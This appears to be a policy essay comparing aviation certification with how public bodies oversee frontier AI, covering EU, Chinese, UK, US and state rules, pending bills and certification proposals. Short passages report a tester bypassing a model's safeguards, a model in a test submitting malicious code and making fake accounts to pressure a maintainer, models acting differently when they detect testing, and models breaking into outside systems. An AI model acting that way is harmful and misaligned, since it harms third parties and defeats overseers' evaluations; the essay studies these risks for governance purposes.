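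Boeing's deliveries of these aircraft to airlines have been delayed, but nobody can say how many months the 2020 Act added, because the same years included a pandemic, design defects and an accident caused by poor production. The FAA also had reason to be more cautious even without a new law. Manufacturers can fairly complain about duplicated paperwork or waiting for an overworked official, but they have less reason to complain about time spent correcting a fault that the earlier process might have let through.

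## Powers over frontier AI that public bodies hold now

Boeing could not deliver the 737-7 for more than eight years after its first flight, because airlines may not fly an aircraft without a certificate. A company that finishes training a frontier AI model in the United States, Britain or the EU can generally release it the same day. Public bodies can question the developer, test the model or impose fines, and in June 2026 the US government in effect forced two models offline. But none of these bodies has all the powers that make an aviation authority effective.

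### The powers compared

An aviation authority relies on six powers:

1. It can forbid release without approval.
2. It can set requirements for a specific product, as the FAA does in a certification basis.
3. It can accept a standard such as DO-178C as proof that a product meets a rule.
4. It can examine the evidence and find whether the product complies.
5. It can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe.
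6. It can have its approvals recognised abroad, which spares manufacturers from starting again in each country.

The first power strengthens the others. Manufacturers follow the accepted standard and hand over evidence largely because they need the certificate.

The table shows which of these powers each body held over frontier AI in early December 2026.

| Body | Forbid release without approval | Set requirements for one model | Accept a standard as proof | Examine and make findings | Withdraw a model | Recognition abroad |
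|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | No | After an evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes, backed by fines | No |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, for public services | In effect, during its review | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | No | If the developer agrees | No | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | No | No | If the developer agrees | No | No |
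| California | No | No | No | Mainly receives reports | No | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | No | No | No | Mainly receives reports | No | No |
| Illinois | No | No | No | Through private auditors, from 2028 | No | No |
| US Commerce Department, through export controls | Used once, on disputed authority | Used once | No | No set procedure | Used once | No |

No row includes recognition abroad. The AI institutes of several countries have run joint tests, but a test result is not an approval, and most governments issue no approvals that others could recognise. Among the powers a government could create on its own, the power to forbid release without approval is missing most often, and only China holds it as a standing power.

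Without a requirement for approval before release, the authority has to discover a danger and justify acting on it. In aviation, an aircraft stays on the ground until the applicant has adequate evidence that its design complies, whereas most AI models can be released without anyone producing such evidence.

Withdrawal is also a weaker substitute in AI than in aviation. The FAA can ground every aircraft of a type, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can practically contain such a model once it is public. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch the model off within hours, faster than any airline can repair a fleet.

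### The EU AI Office

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. The Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, so there is little record of their use. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but it did not propose changing the August date for general-purpose models. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act.

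The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It does not need permission to release the model. High-risk systems do need an assessment before sale, but that assessment concerns a particular use, and the company often carries it out itself.

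Once a model is on the market, the Office has considerable powers. The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act. If those are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model directly, appoint outside experts and require access to the source code. It can then request under Article 93 that the developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

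Although the Act uses the word "request", a developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. This is a serious deterrent, but a developer might risk the fine if it expected to lose more by withdrawing its model. An airline has no such option when an authority grounds its fleet, because each flight would be illegal.

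The Act treats standards much as aviation treats DO-178C. Until a harmonised European standard exists, a developer may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Independent experts drafted the current code after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A developer that rejects the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta refused to sign the code and was not barred from the EU market, whereas an airliner maker that rejected DO-178C would have to persuade the regulator to accept its own method before it could sell the aircraft.

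The code's safety chapter also asks each company to define the level of systemic risk it considers acceptable and to justify that choice to the AI Office, whereas in aviation the authority decides how rare a catastrophic failure must be.

### China's filing system

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) come closest to prior approval. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with six other government bodies. They require providers to complete a security assessment and a filing if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any popular chatbot could.

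In practice, officials review the application and test the model, and companies wait for the filing to go through before they launch, though the measures do not call it a licence. The Cyberspace Administration reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024. After a filing goes through, officials can still inspect the service, require the company to explain its training data and algorithms, and order it to suspend the service.

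The assessment follows a published technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), which later became the basis of a national standard. The 2024 version asks a company to do the following, among other things:

- Build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and check the answers to at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% must be acceptable.
- Test the model on questions it ought to refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of them.
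- Test it on harmless questions that might look sensitive. It may refuse no more than 5% of them.

China has therefore applied a form of prior approval to hundreds of AI services without stopping its companies from releasing new ones. But the standard mostly covers the content of a chatbot's answers, including whether they contradict "core socialist values", discriminate or infringe someone's rights. An official can check that with a sample of questions. It is much harder to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, or would evade its developer's control if it had the chance. A test that allows one answer in ten to fail would also be useless for dangers where a single failure is enough to cause the harm.

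The measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer could build a dangerous model for its own use without making a filing. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is non-binding guidance.

### Two institutes without legal force

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the clearest examples of public bodies with technical skill but no legal power over frontier AI. The British institute is part of the government's science and technology department, and CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. In late 2024 the two institutes, which then had other names, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and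 a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The developers had agreed to give them access. The institutes could have told the developers and the public about anything alarming they found, but they could not have stopped the release of either model.

Under this arrangement, a company may be franker with testers who cannot punish it, and an institute with no licences to process can spend its time on research. But the company decides whether testers get access and for how long, and it is likely to be least willing when it is behind schedule or expects a bad result. The FAA's engineers, by contrast, can wait for a missing report, because the manufacturer cannot deliver the aircraft until it submits the report.

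In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up federal testing of AI models and gave the main decisions to agencies other than NIST. *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, by the law firm Alston & Bird, describes the process. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST's director is only consulted on the tests.

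Developers take part voluntarily under the order. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes a clause saying that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This rules out an approval system like the FDA's for medicines, although some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI" before the order, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

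The White House finalised the framework for this testing in August but had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. Some secrecy about tests for cyberattacks is reasonable, since the details could help attackers or let a developer train its model to pass. But unlike the certification basis of a Boeing or Airbus aircraft, which anyone can look up, neither the procedure nor the threshold for these tests is public, so outsiders cannot check whether the government treats companies alike.

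### State laws on developers' own promises

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

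In aviation terms, each developer writes its own certification basis, and the state can penalise developers that don't follow theirs. This makes published promises harder to abandon quietly, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to keep them modest, because the law sets no minimum level of safety that a framework must achieve.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature dropped that prohibition when they negotiated the final text.

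Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Private auditors will see material that no state official has examined, but a bad audit will not by itself force a developer to withdraw a model.

### The export-control order of June 2026

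The Commerce Department is the clearest example of a public body that has legal power but no technical procedure to guide its use. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before any export or transfer of the models, including to foreign nationals employed by Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

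*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the dispute behind the letter. A tester, reportedly from Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

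The legal authority was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries but applied to every foreign national. Export rules can treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a chatbot user receives only answers, not the weights or code, and the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers. The essay calls this argument doubtful because the same rules do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner as an export, even though an expert could work out some of the source code from it. A company other than Anthropic challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

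The department then relaxed the restriction in stages. On 26 June it let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, as Reddie describes, and allowed access for Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models after a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

For 18 days, an American department had something like an aviation authority's powers over two models, deciding who could use them and on what terms. But an airworthiness directive specifies the unsafe condition and how to correct it, and the manufacturer usually knows which rule its product has broken. No published rule set how resistant a model's safeguards had to be, so Anthropic had no standard to meet beforehand. Even if the government was right about the danger, other developers could learn little from the episode about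 how to avoid the same treatment.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill would give the Commerce Department a proper procedure. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
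|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess its risks continuously |

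A new under secretary at the department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which no state law does, and would license the verification organisations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require each licence applicant to submit its proposed tests and methods. The under secretary would have to find them adequate before granting a licence, and revoke the licence if technology made them obsolete. The government would therefore accept means of compliance indirectly, by approving each verifier's methods, which might differ between verifiers.

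The verifiers would have to judge whether a developer's precautions reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as precautions good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A verifier who expected a model to cure several diseases could therefore accept a level of danger that would be unacceptable in a less useful model. The FAA, by contrast, does not let a manufacturer accept a higher chance of a crash because the aircraft will be very useful. The bill's approach may be sensible for a general-purpose technology, but verifiers would have to forecast a model's benefits to society as well as its failures, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

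No verifier's approval would be necessary for release. If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company:

1. A provisional order could follow a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to correct the problem, but not if the danger was too urgent. The order would expire after 45 days.
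2. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days. The secretary could renew it only with a new finding.
3. The company could ask for a rapid hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

In urgent cases, this resembles the FAA's emergency orders. The power over internal use goes beyond what most other laws offer and addresses a risk that hardly arises with airliners. A model with internet access might do harm before its developer releases it to anyone, while an unfinished aircraft in a hangar endangers few people.

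The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent a repeat of the June letter on those grounds, but a department could still try to describe its concern as something else, such as espionage.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the new office would be unprepared and short of resources. It predicts that the office would have fewer resources than CAISI would have had under an earlier draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which had a section on CAISI. This is a forecast about money that Congress has not yet voted on. But the FAA's record supports the worry, since a strong legal power is of little use if the people who hold it cannot judge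 what a company tells them.

The essay also notes that the under secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, some dangerous models would fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend it to cover them.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company said that the draft reflected policies it had been advocating since June. It differs from the FRONTIER Act chiefly in how hard it would be for the government to act:

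| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | Organisations that the Commerce Department licenses | Evaluators that register with the department |
| Who sets standards for them | The under secretary | Nobody |
| Who can block a model | The secretary of commerce | A federal court, if the department petitions it |
| State laws on frontier safety | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden; states also could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

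The draft's threshold for blocking a model is a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

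Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, so a judge with no technical staff might have to settle a dispute about how a model behaves. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. The department would have to prove the risk, so the judge would presumably also hear about the harm of leaving the model available, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objects that the draft does not mention that harm.

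Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research. The events of June partly justify Anthropic's caution. Rozenshtein records that just before the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, together with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic then lost its two newest models on disputed facts, which gave it good reason to want a judge involved.

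But aviation protects companies from arbitrary decisions without requiring the authority to win in court before it acts. The FAA's emergency orders take effect immediately, and a certificate holder who disputes the emergency gets a ruling from an independent board within days. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this arrangement. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available during the court case, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the danger be imminent.

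After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 20 October 2026).

### The prospects for federal law

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by September, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan (*US HB9925*, 2026).

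The White House has sent mixed signals on AI regulation. Its June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by refusing to hold back the industry with "overly burdensome regulation". On 4 October, after a summer of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, Trump created a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force had told AI companies to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

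Neither bill would require approval before a model is released in the United States. The stronger one would add licensed verifiers and a defined way to withdraw a model, but a developer could still release a model before any verifier had finished assessing it.

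## Proposals for an AI certifying authority and the lessons of delegation

The AI laws of Europe and the American states do not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, and neither would the bills before Congress. Researchers have designed systems that would require it, and two of these follow aviation closely. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a national regulator certify each frontier model, roughly as the FAA certifies an aircraft design. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify countries. Both proposals are old for this field, and some of their assumptions no longer hold.

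### A type certificate for a model

Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration inside the US Department of Energy. A project would go through five stages, and the developer would need the regulator's consent to move from one to the next:

1. The developer reports how much computing power it plans to use for training. Normally only models above 10²⁶ operations go further, but the regulator can call in a smaller one with an unusual design.
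2. The developer applies for permission to train. It specifies the model and its training data, and predicts how capable the model will be at set points during training. It also shows that its safety measures and data centres are adequate for a model of that ability.
3. During training, the developer tests saved versions of the model against its predictions. Meanwhile the regulator draws up a certification basis, and the developer plans the tests that will show compliance with it.
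4. The developer runs the tests and argues from the results that the model meets each requirement. The regulator, which has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the tests and makes its findings. If it is satisfied, it issues a "deployment card" listing the permitted uses, and any other use is illegal.
5. After release, the developer retests the model periodically, reports incidents and admits inspectors.

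A board of officials and independent experts would take the main decisions and choose how closely to examine each project.

Requiring permission to train a model is the largest departure from aviation. An aircraft manufacturer may build a prototype without permission, but a prototype is hard to steal. Thieves can copy a trained model, and its developer can use it long before releasing it to the public. The developer also has a reason to make its forecasts accurate, because overestimating the model's abilities means paying for security it doesn't need, and underestimating them may lead the regulator to pause the training run.

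The certification basis would work much as it does for an airliner. Each requirement should be specific enough to test, such as a maximum rate of biased answers on a published set of questions. Unusual abilities would call for special conditions. For example, if tests during training suggested that a model could browse the web by itself, the regulator might require it to obey the instructions that websites publish for automated visitors. An airliner's basis starts from the hundreds of sections in Part 25, but Salvador gives a procedure for agreeing on rules without writing an equivalent general list.

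Salvador grades twelve practical obstacles to the proposal and rates five "deep", meaning that approval is unlikely to work without much more research. The five are secret use of a model, writing the requirements, showing that a model meets them, delay, and choosing which models to cover.

The last of these has become more pressing. In 2024 no model was known to have passed 10²⁶ operations. Salvador cites a forecast that the cost of training a model as capable as that figure then implied would fall from over $150 million to about $1 million by 2028. A regulator that keeps the threshold fixed will miss capable models trained with less computing power, but lowering it may bring in far more applicants than the regulator can examine. Salvador suggests several tiers of scrutiny and a power to raise or lower the threshold. The FRONTIER Act has tiers, but its lowest starts at the same 10²⁶ operations,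 and officials could only raise that figure.

### The comparison with drugs

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), take the US Food and Drug Administration as their model and are more doubtful. Salvador quotes them on both sides of the question. They argue that approval makes companies test more, because the regulator's standard is usually higher than the company's own. A company that expects to need further approvals also has a reason to behave well in front of the regulator.

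Carpenter and Ezell mainly doubt that regulators would have the evidence they need. They write that approval belongs to "the world of large samples and well-defined risks". A drug regulator can compare thousands of patients who took a medicine with thousands who did not, and it has a century of past harms to learn from. The worst harms a frontier model might cause may never have happened before. They warn of the "Lucretius problem", in which regulators assume that no future harm will be much worse than those they have already seen.

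Aviation practice partly resolves this doubt, because the FAA also lacks large samples of catastrophic software failures and relies instead on failure analysis and development assurance. But failure analysis depends on engineers knowing what each part does. Nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to its parts in the same way, so an AI authority would lack both the drug regulator's statistics and the aviation regulator's understanding of the product.

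### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues start from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets minimum standards for aviation and audits how well each country applies them. ICAO does not license airlines or pilots and has little power to punish anyone. Its standards matter because countries enforce them against each other. The FAA, for instance, checks whether other countries meet the standards. If a country fails, the FAA can bar its airlines from operating in the United States.

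The proposed International AI Organization would certify countries that adopt its minimum standards and can enforce them. Member countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries specialised chips. A country might have to adopt these trade restrictions to obtain its own certificate. Enforcing an agreement normally takes coordination between countries, but this requirement would make enforcement the default unless they coordinated to avoid it. National regulators would deal with the companies, which should ease fears that international inspectors would pass on trade secrets.

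The plan assumed that the leading countries would soon license AI or do something close to it. Three years later, China's filing system is the nearest example. Agreement on minimum standards, the plan's other condition, also looks distant. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that places such as the EU, Korea and Singapore regulate much the same subjects in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen of the twenty define the kind of AI they want to govern, but only the EU and Korea define it by a property of the model itself, with a numerical threshold. An inspector could hardly certify that two countries meet the same standard if their laws cover different models.

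*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) makes the less demanding proposal that accredited private bodies certify both a company's management and its products against shared standards. Regulators with different laws could then rely on the same certificate. The FAA and EASA do something similar when they accept DO-178C evidence, but each had first satisfied itself that the other's whole system was sound. Regulators would need comparable trust to rely on an accredited certificate, and few governments have an AI regulator with enough experience for another regulator to judge.

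### Requirements and tests

If an authority refused certificates without agreed requirements, its refusals would be hard to distinguish from arbitrary ones. Salvador replies that the first certification bases could rely on broad principles and become more specific with experience. The FAA's rule on system failures, which came well before the first DO-178, is a precedent, but everyone knew which outcome that rule was meant to prevent. An AI authority would have to list both the harms and how they could happen, and two failures that look harmless separately might be dangerous together.

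Tests of AI models are also less reliable than a regulator would want. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside assessment as of the end of 2025 and found that most evaluators could only query a model as an ordinary customer would. Some test questions had already appeared in models' training data, and some tests did not measure what they were supposed to.

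The UK AI Security Institute added a further reason for doubt in October 2026, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In a July test with internet access enabled and safeguards against hacking disabled, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone does not show whether they are safer or only behave better when they recognise a test. The evidence also suggests that there is no simple answer for Mythos 5, because telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less.

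Car regulators have faced a version of this problem. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions in laboratory tests but not on the road. The company misled officials about the discrepancy until an employee disobeyed instructions and told them. Volkswagen's engineers built that behaviour deliberately, but an AI model could acquire it in training without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it.

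An authority could respond by examining the model's internal workings, keeping some tests secret and monitoring the model's behavior after release. These measures would help, but nobody has shown that they are enough. The remaining dispute is over what an authority should do when no one can demonstrate that a model is safe. Aviation regulators withhold the certificate in such cases, which is why neural networks are still rare in critical flight systems. The same rule for frontier AI could halt new releases until the tests improve. Some supporters of approval would welcome that, while opponents would call it in effect a ban. If the authority instead approved models using tests it did not trust, the certificate would mostly reassure people without good reason.

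### Updates, internal use and published weights

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers frequently adjust their models and the software around them. They propose that every conclusion should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Salvador would let a developer make safety fixes to a released model after notifying the regulator, then repeat a sample of the tests while the model stays in use. Both proposals require defining which changes matter, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed definition.

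Use inside the company is harder to police. A developer could copy a model straight after a supervised training run and let its own engineers use it. Requiring permission to train would help, because the regulator would at least know that the model exists. It would also cover the stage at which several models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, which a certificate for public release would not. Beyond that, the regulator would depend on informants and on "compute accounting", tracking a company's computing power closely enough to notice undeclared work. Brundage and colleagues think it is very difficult at present to design audits that could reliably detect undisclosed training runs.

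Once a developer has published a model's weights, a deployment card has little effect, because anyone can run the model for any purpose and train away its safeguards. Salvador would test each model with the techniques its users will have, so a company that wanted to publish weights would have to show that the model remains safe after tampering. The test is logical, but a highly capable model might never pass it. A national authority also cannot stop its citizens from downloading a model published abroad. The import rules of Trager and colleagues would put pressure on businesses that sell products openly, but would do much less about a criminal with a copy of the weights.

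### Delay, staff and foreign competition

When Salvador wrote, a developer typically released a new generation of models every one or two years. Major versions now come out within months of each other. The proposal saves time by planning the tests while the model trains and reviewing evidence as soon as it is ready. It also notes that the FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, but after 11 months a frontier model would no longer be at the frontier. AI does have the advantage that a regulator can repeat an automated test far faster than a flight test or a clinical trial. A short route for small updates, like the one for minor changes to aircraft, would also help.

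The people who could do this work are scarce. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists. In the United States, about 9% of people with doctorates work in government, but only about 5% of those with doctorates in AI do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from its case study of the FAA that shortages of expertise and testing methods are the most likely to hold back federal agencies.

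Salvador hopes that the small number of applicants will keep the workload manageable and suggests using academics as consultants. Another suggestion is to delegate much of the routine work to trusted developers, so that only senior officials would need rare technical knowledge. The FAA defended its organisation-wide delegations on very similar grounds, and later had too few engineers to supervise Boeing's representatives. An AI authority that delegated from the start would have no earlier period of close supervision to draw on.

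The last objection is that approval would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. Salvador rates delay as one of the deep obstacles. But a foreign company selling in the United States would have to meet the same rules, as Airbus does with the FAA, and China has put hundreds of services through its own review without stopping its industry. Neither point covers models that a government or company uses privately, where an advantage might matter most. Two rivals could agree to restrain those models only if each could check on the other, and Brundage and colleagues judge that the necessary audits are not yet feasible.

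### A protected line and an authority that understands

Participants in this debate mostly cite the 737 MAX as a warning. Salvador cites Boeing as an applicant that misled its regulator. Brundage and colleagues conclude that "self-certification and delegation of audits create dangerous conflicts of interest". The certification record supports narrower lessons, some of which apply to AI better than others.

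Boeing's representatives stayed silent about the test pilot's slow response to MCAS, which is a strong argument for giving AI testers a protected way to report to a public body. This would be useful even without reliable tests or a power to refuse release. Salvador recommends rewards as well as protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, awarded more than $500 million to informants in 2021 alone. A right to report may still not be enough, because testers can choose not to use it, so an AI law could list results that they must report, such as signs that a model conceals its abilities. The public body must also be able to understand the reports and act on them.

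It's less obvious how an AI authority could understand the product for itself. In some ways its task would be easier than the FAA's. Officials with a copy of a model can run thousands of tests overnight, which nobody can do with a jet engine, and the UK institute has shown that a government can recruit people able to run difficult ones. But an AI developer may not know everything its own model can do, so the authority could have gaps in its knowledge even if the developer were completely honest. Boeing's engineers, by contrast, knew what MCAS did and could have told the FAA. Downer's argument that engineers learn a technology by building it also applies to AI, so an authority would probably need some staff who have trained large models. Most of those people work for the companies it would regulate.

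### Novel findings, changed products and compliance

After the crashes, Congress restricted what the FAA could delegate on critical features. The same principle would leave very little to delegate at first in frontier AI. Under EASA's grid, a demonstration that is critical, novel and complex belongs in one of the two highest classes of scrutiny, even if the company has an excellent record. Most important questions about a new frontier model would fit that description. Delegation would save effort only as some tests became routine, such as measuring how often a model refuses plainly harmful requests.

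Boeing's classification of an MCAS malfunction shows why the developer should not decide which findings are critical. An AI authority could publish its own list of critical abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or evading human control. It should base the list on the worst a model could do, regardless of the developer's intended use.

The lesson about changed products applies best to AI. AI developers change their products far more often than Boeing does. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous when someone connects it to a web browser or a company's computers, much as the MAX's old sensors became critical once MCAS relied on them. Salvador would certify the model but not the systems built with it. The proposal partly compensates by testing the model with the add-on software available at the time and retesting as better software appears.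 The Joint Authorities Technical Review's advice would go further, because it treats the whole product as affected until the applicant shows otherwise.

A model could also meet every requirement and still be unsafe. Salvador wants a list of requirements sufficient to give high confidence in any model that meets them. No such list existed even for the 737, after half a century of experience. Salvador would also have the board make an overall judgement before release, as the FAA does. An AI authority would need this power more than the FAA does, since its rules would be newer and less complete, but the power would also be easier to misuse. The order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 cited no published safety requirement. Officials with a broad power to refuse release could make more decisions like it unless they had to give written reasons and face a quick, independent appeal.

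### Where the comparison fails

Strictly speaking, frontier AI has no delegation to reform, because the employees who test models at AI companies do not act for a public authority. If an engineer in Boeing's ODA refused to sign a finding, the company had to satisfy them, find another authorised person or go to the FAA. Testers at an AI company may be just as skilled and conscientious, but if a manager overrules them, the release can go ahead. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, said that nobody forces the leading developers to work with outside experts and that "They kind of write their own rules", as The Decoder reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

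The 737 MAX crashes exposed the faults of a system in which company engineers had public duties under the law and an authority could withhold the certificate. Most AI developers work under neither condition, so even an AI version of Boeing's ODA would add both. The danger is that the public might trust the certificate more than it deserved.

Other differences affect how much an authority could achieve:

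- Aircraft designers can assume that pilots want to land safely. Many of the people who test a model's limits want it to cause harm, so an assessor has to anticipate deliberate misuse as well as malfunction.
- A crash kills the manufacturer's customers and damages sales of the type. A cyberattack carried out with an AI model may hurt people who have never dealt with its developer.
- Aviation's leaders supported the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought the industry could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. AI companies have found a mass market without certificates.

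The last difference may matter most politically. A government that required approval for frontier AI would be imposing it on companies that already sell their products, probably against the wishes of some of them, and without an accident on the scale that led to stricter drug rules.

### What private audits can detect

American lawmakers have mostly turned to private auditors. Illinois will require auditors who are independent of the developer (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026) and who have suitable experience and access to all the necessary material (DLA Piper, 2026).

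Several states are trying a related idea called the *independent verification organisation*, which is a private body that a government approves to assess AI systems. California's governor signed two bills on outside assessment in September 2026. One has the state designate these organisations, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. The other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, CIO Dive reported. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot, and Virginia has told officials to study whether the idea is feasible.

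*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, which sponsored the Californian designation bill, describes how the model would have worked under a federal draft from June 2026. Verifiers licensed by CAISI would have reported violations and imminent threats to attorneys general, who could then have gone to court. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the following month, would instead let the secretary of commerce issue orders directly, which matters because a verifier's warning is less useful if no one can act on it quickly.

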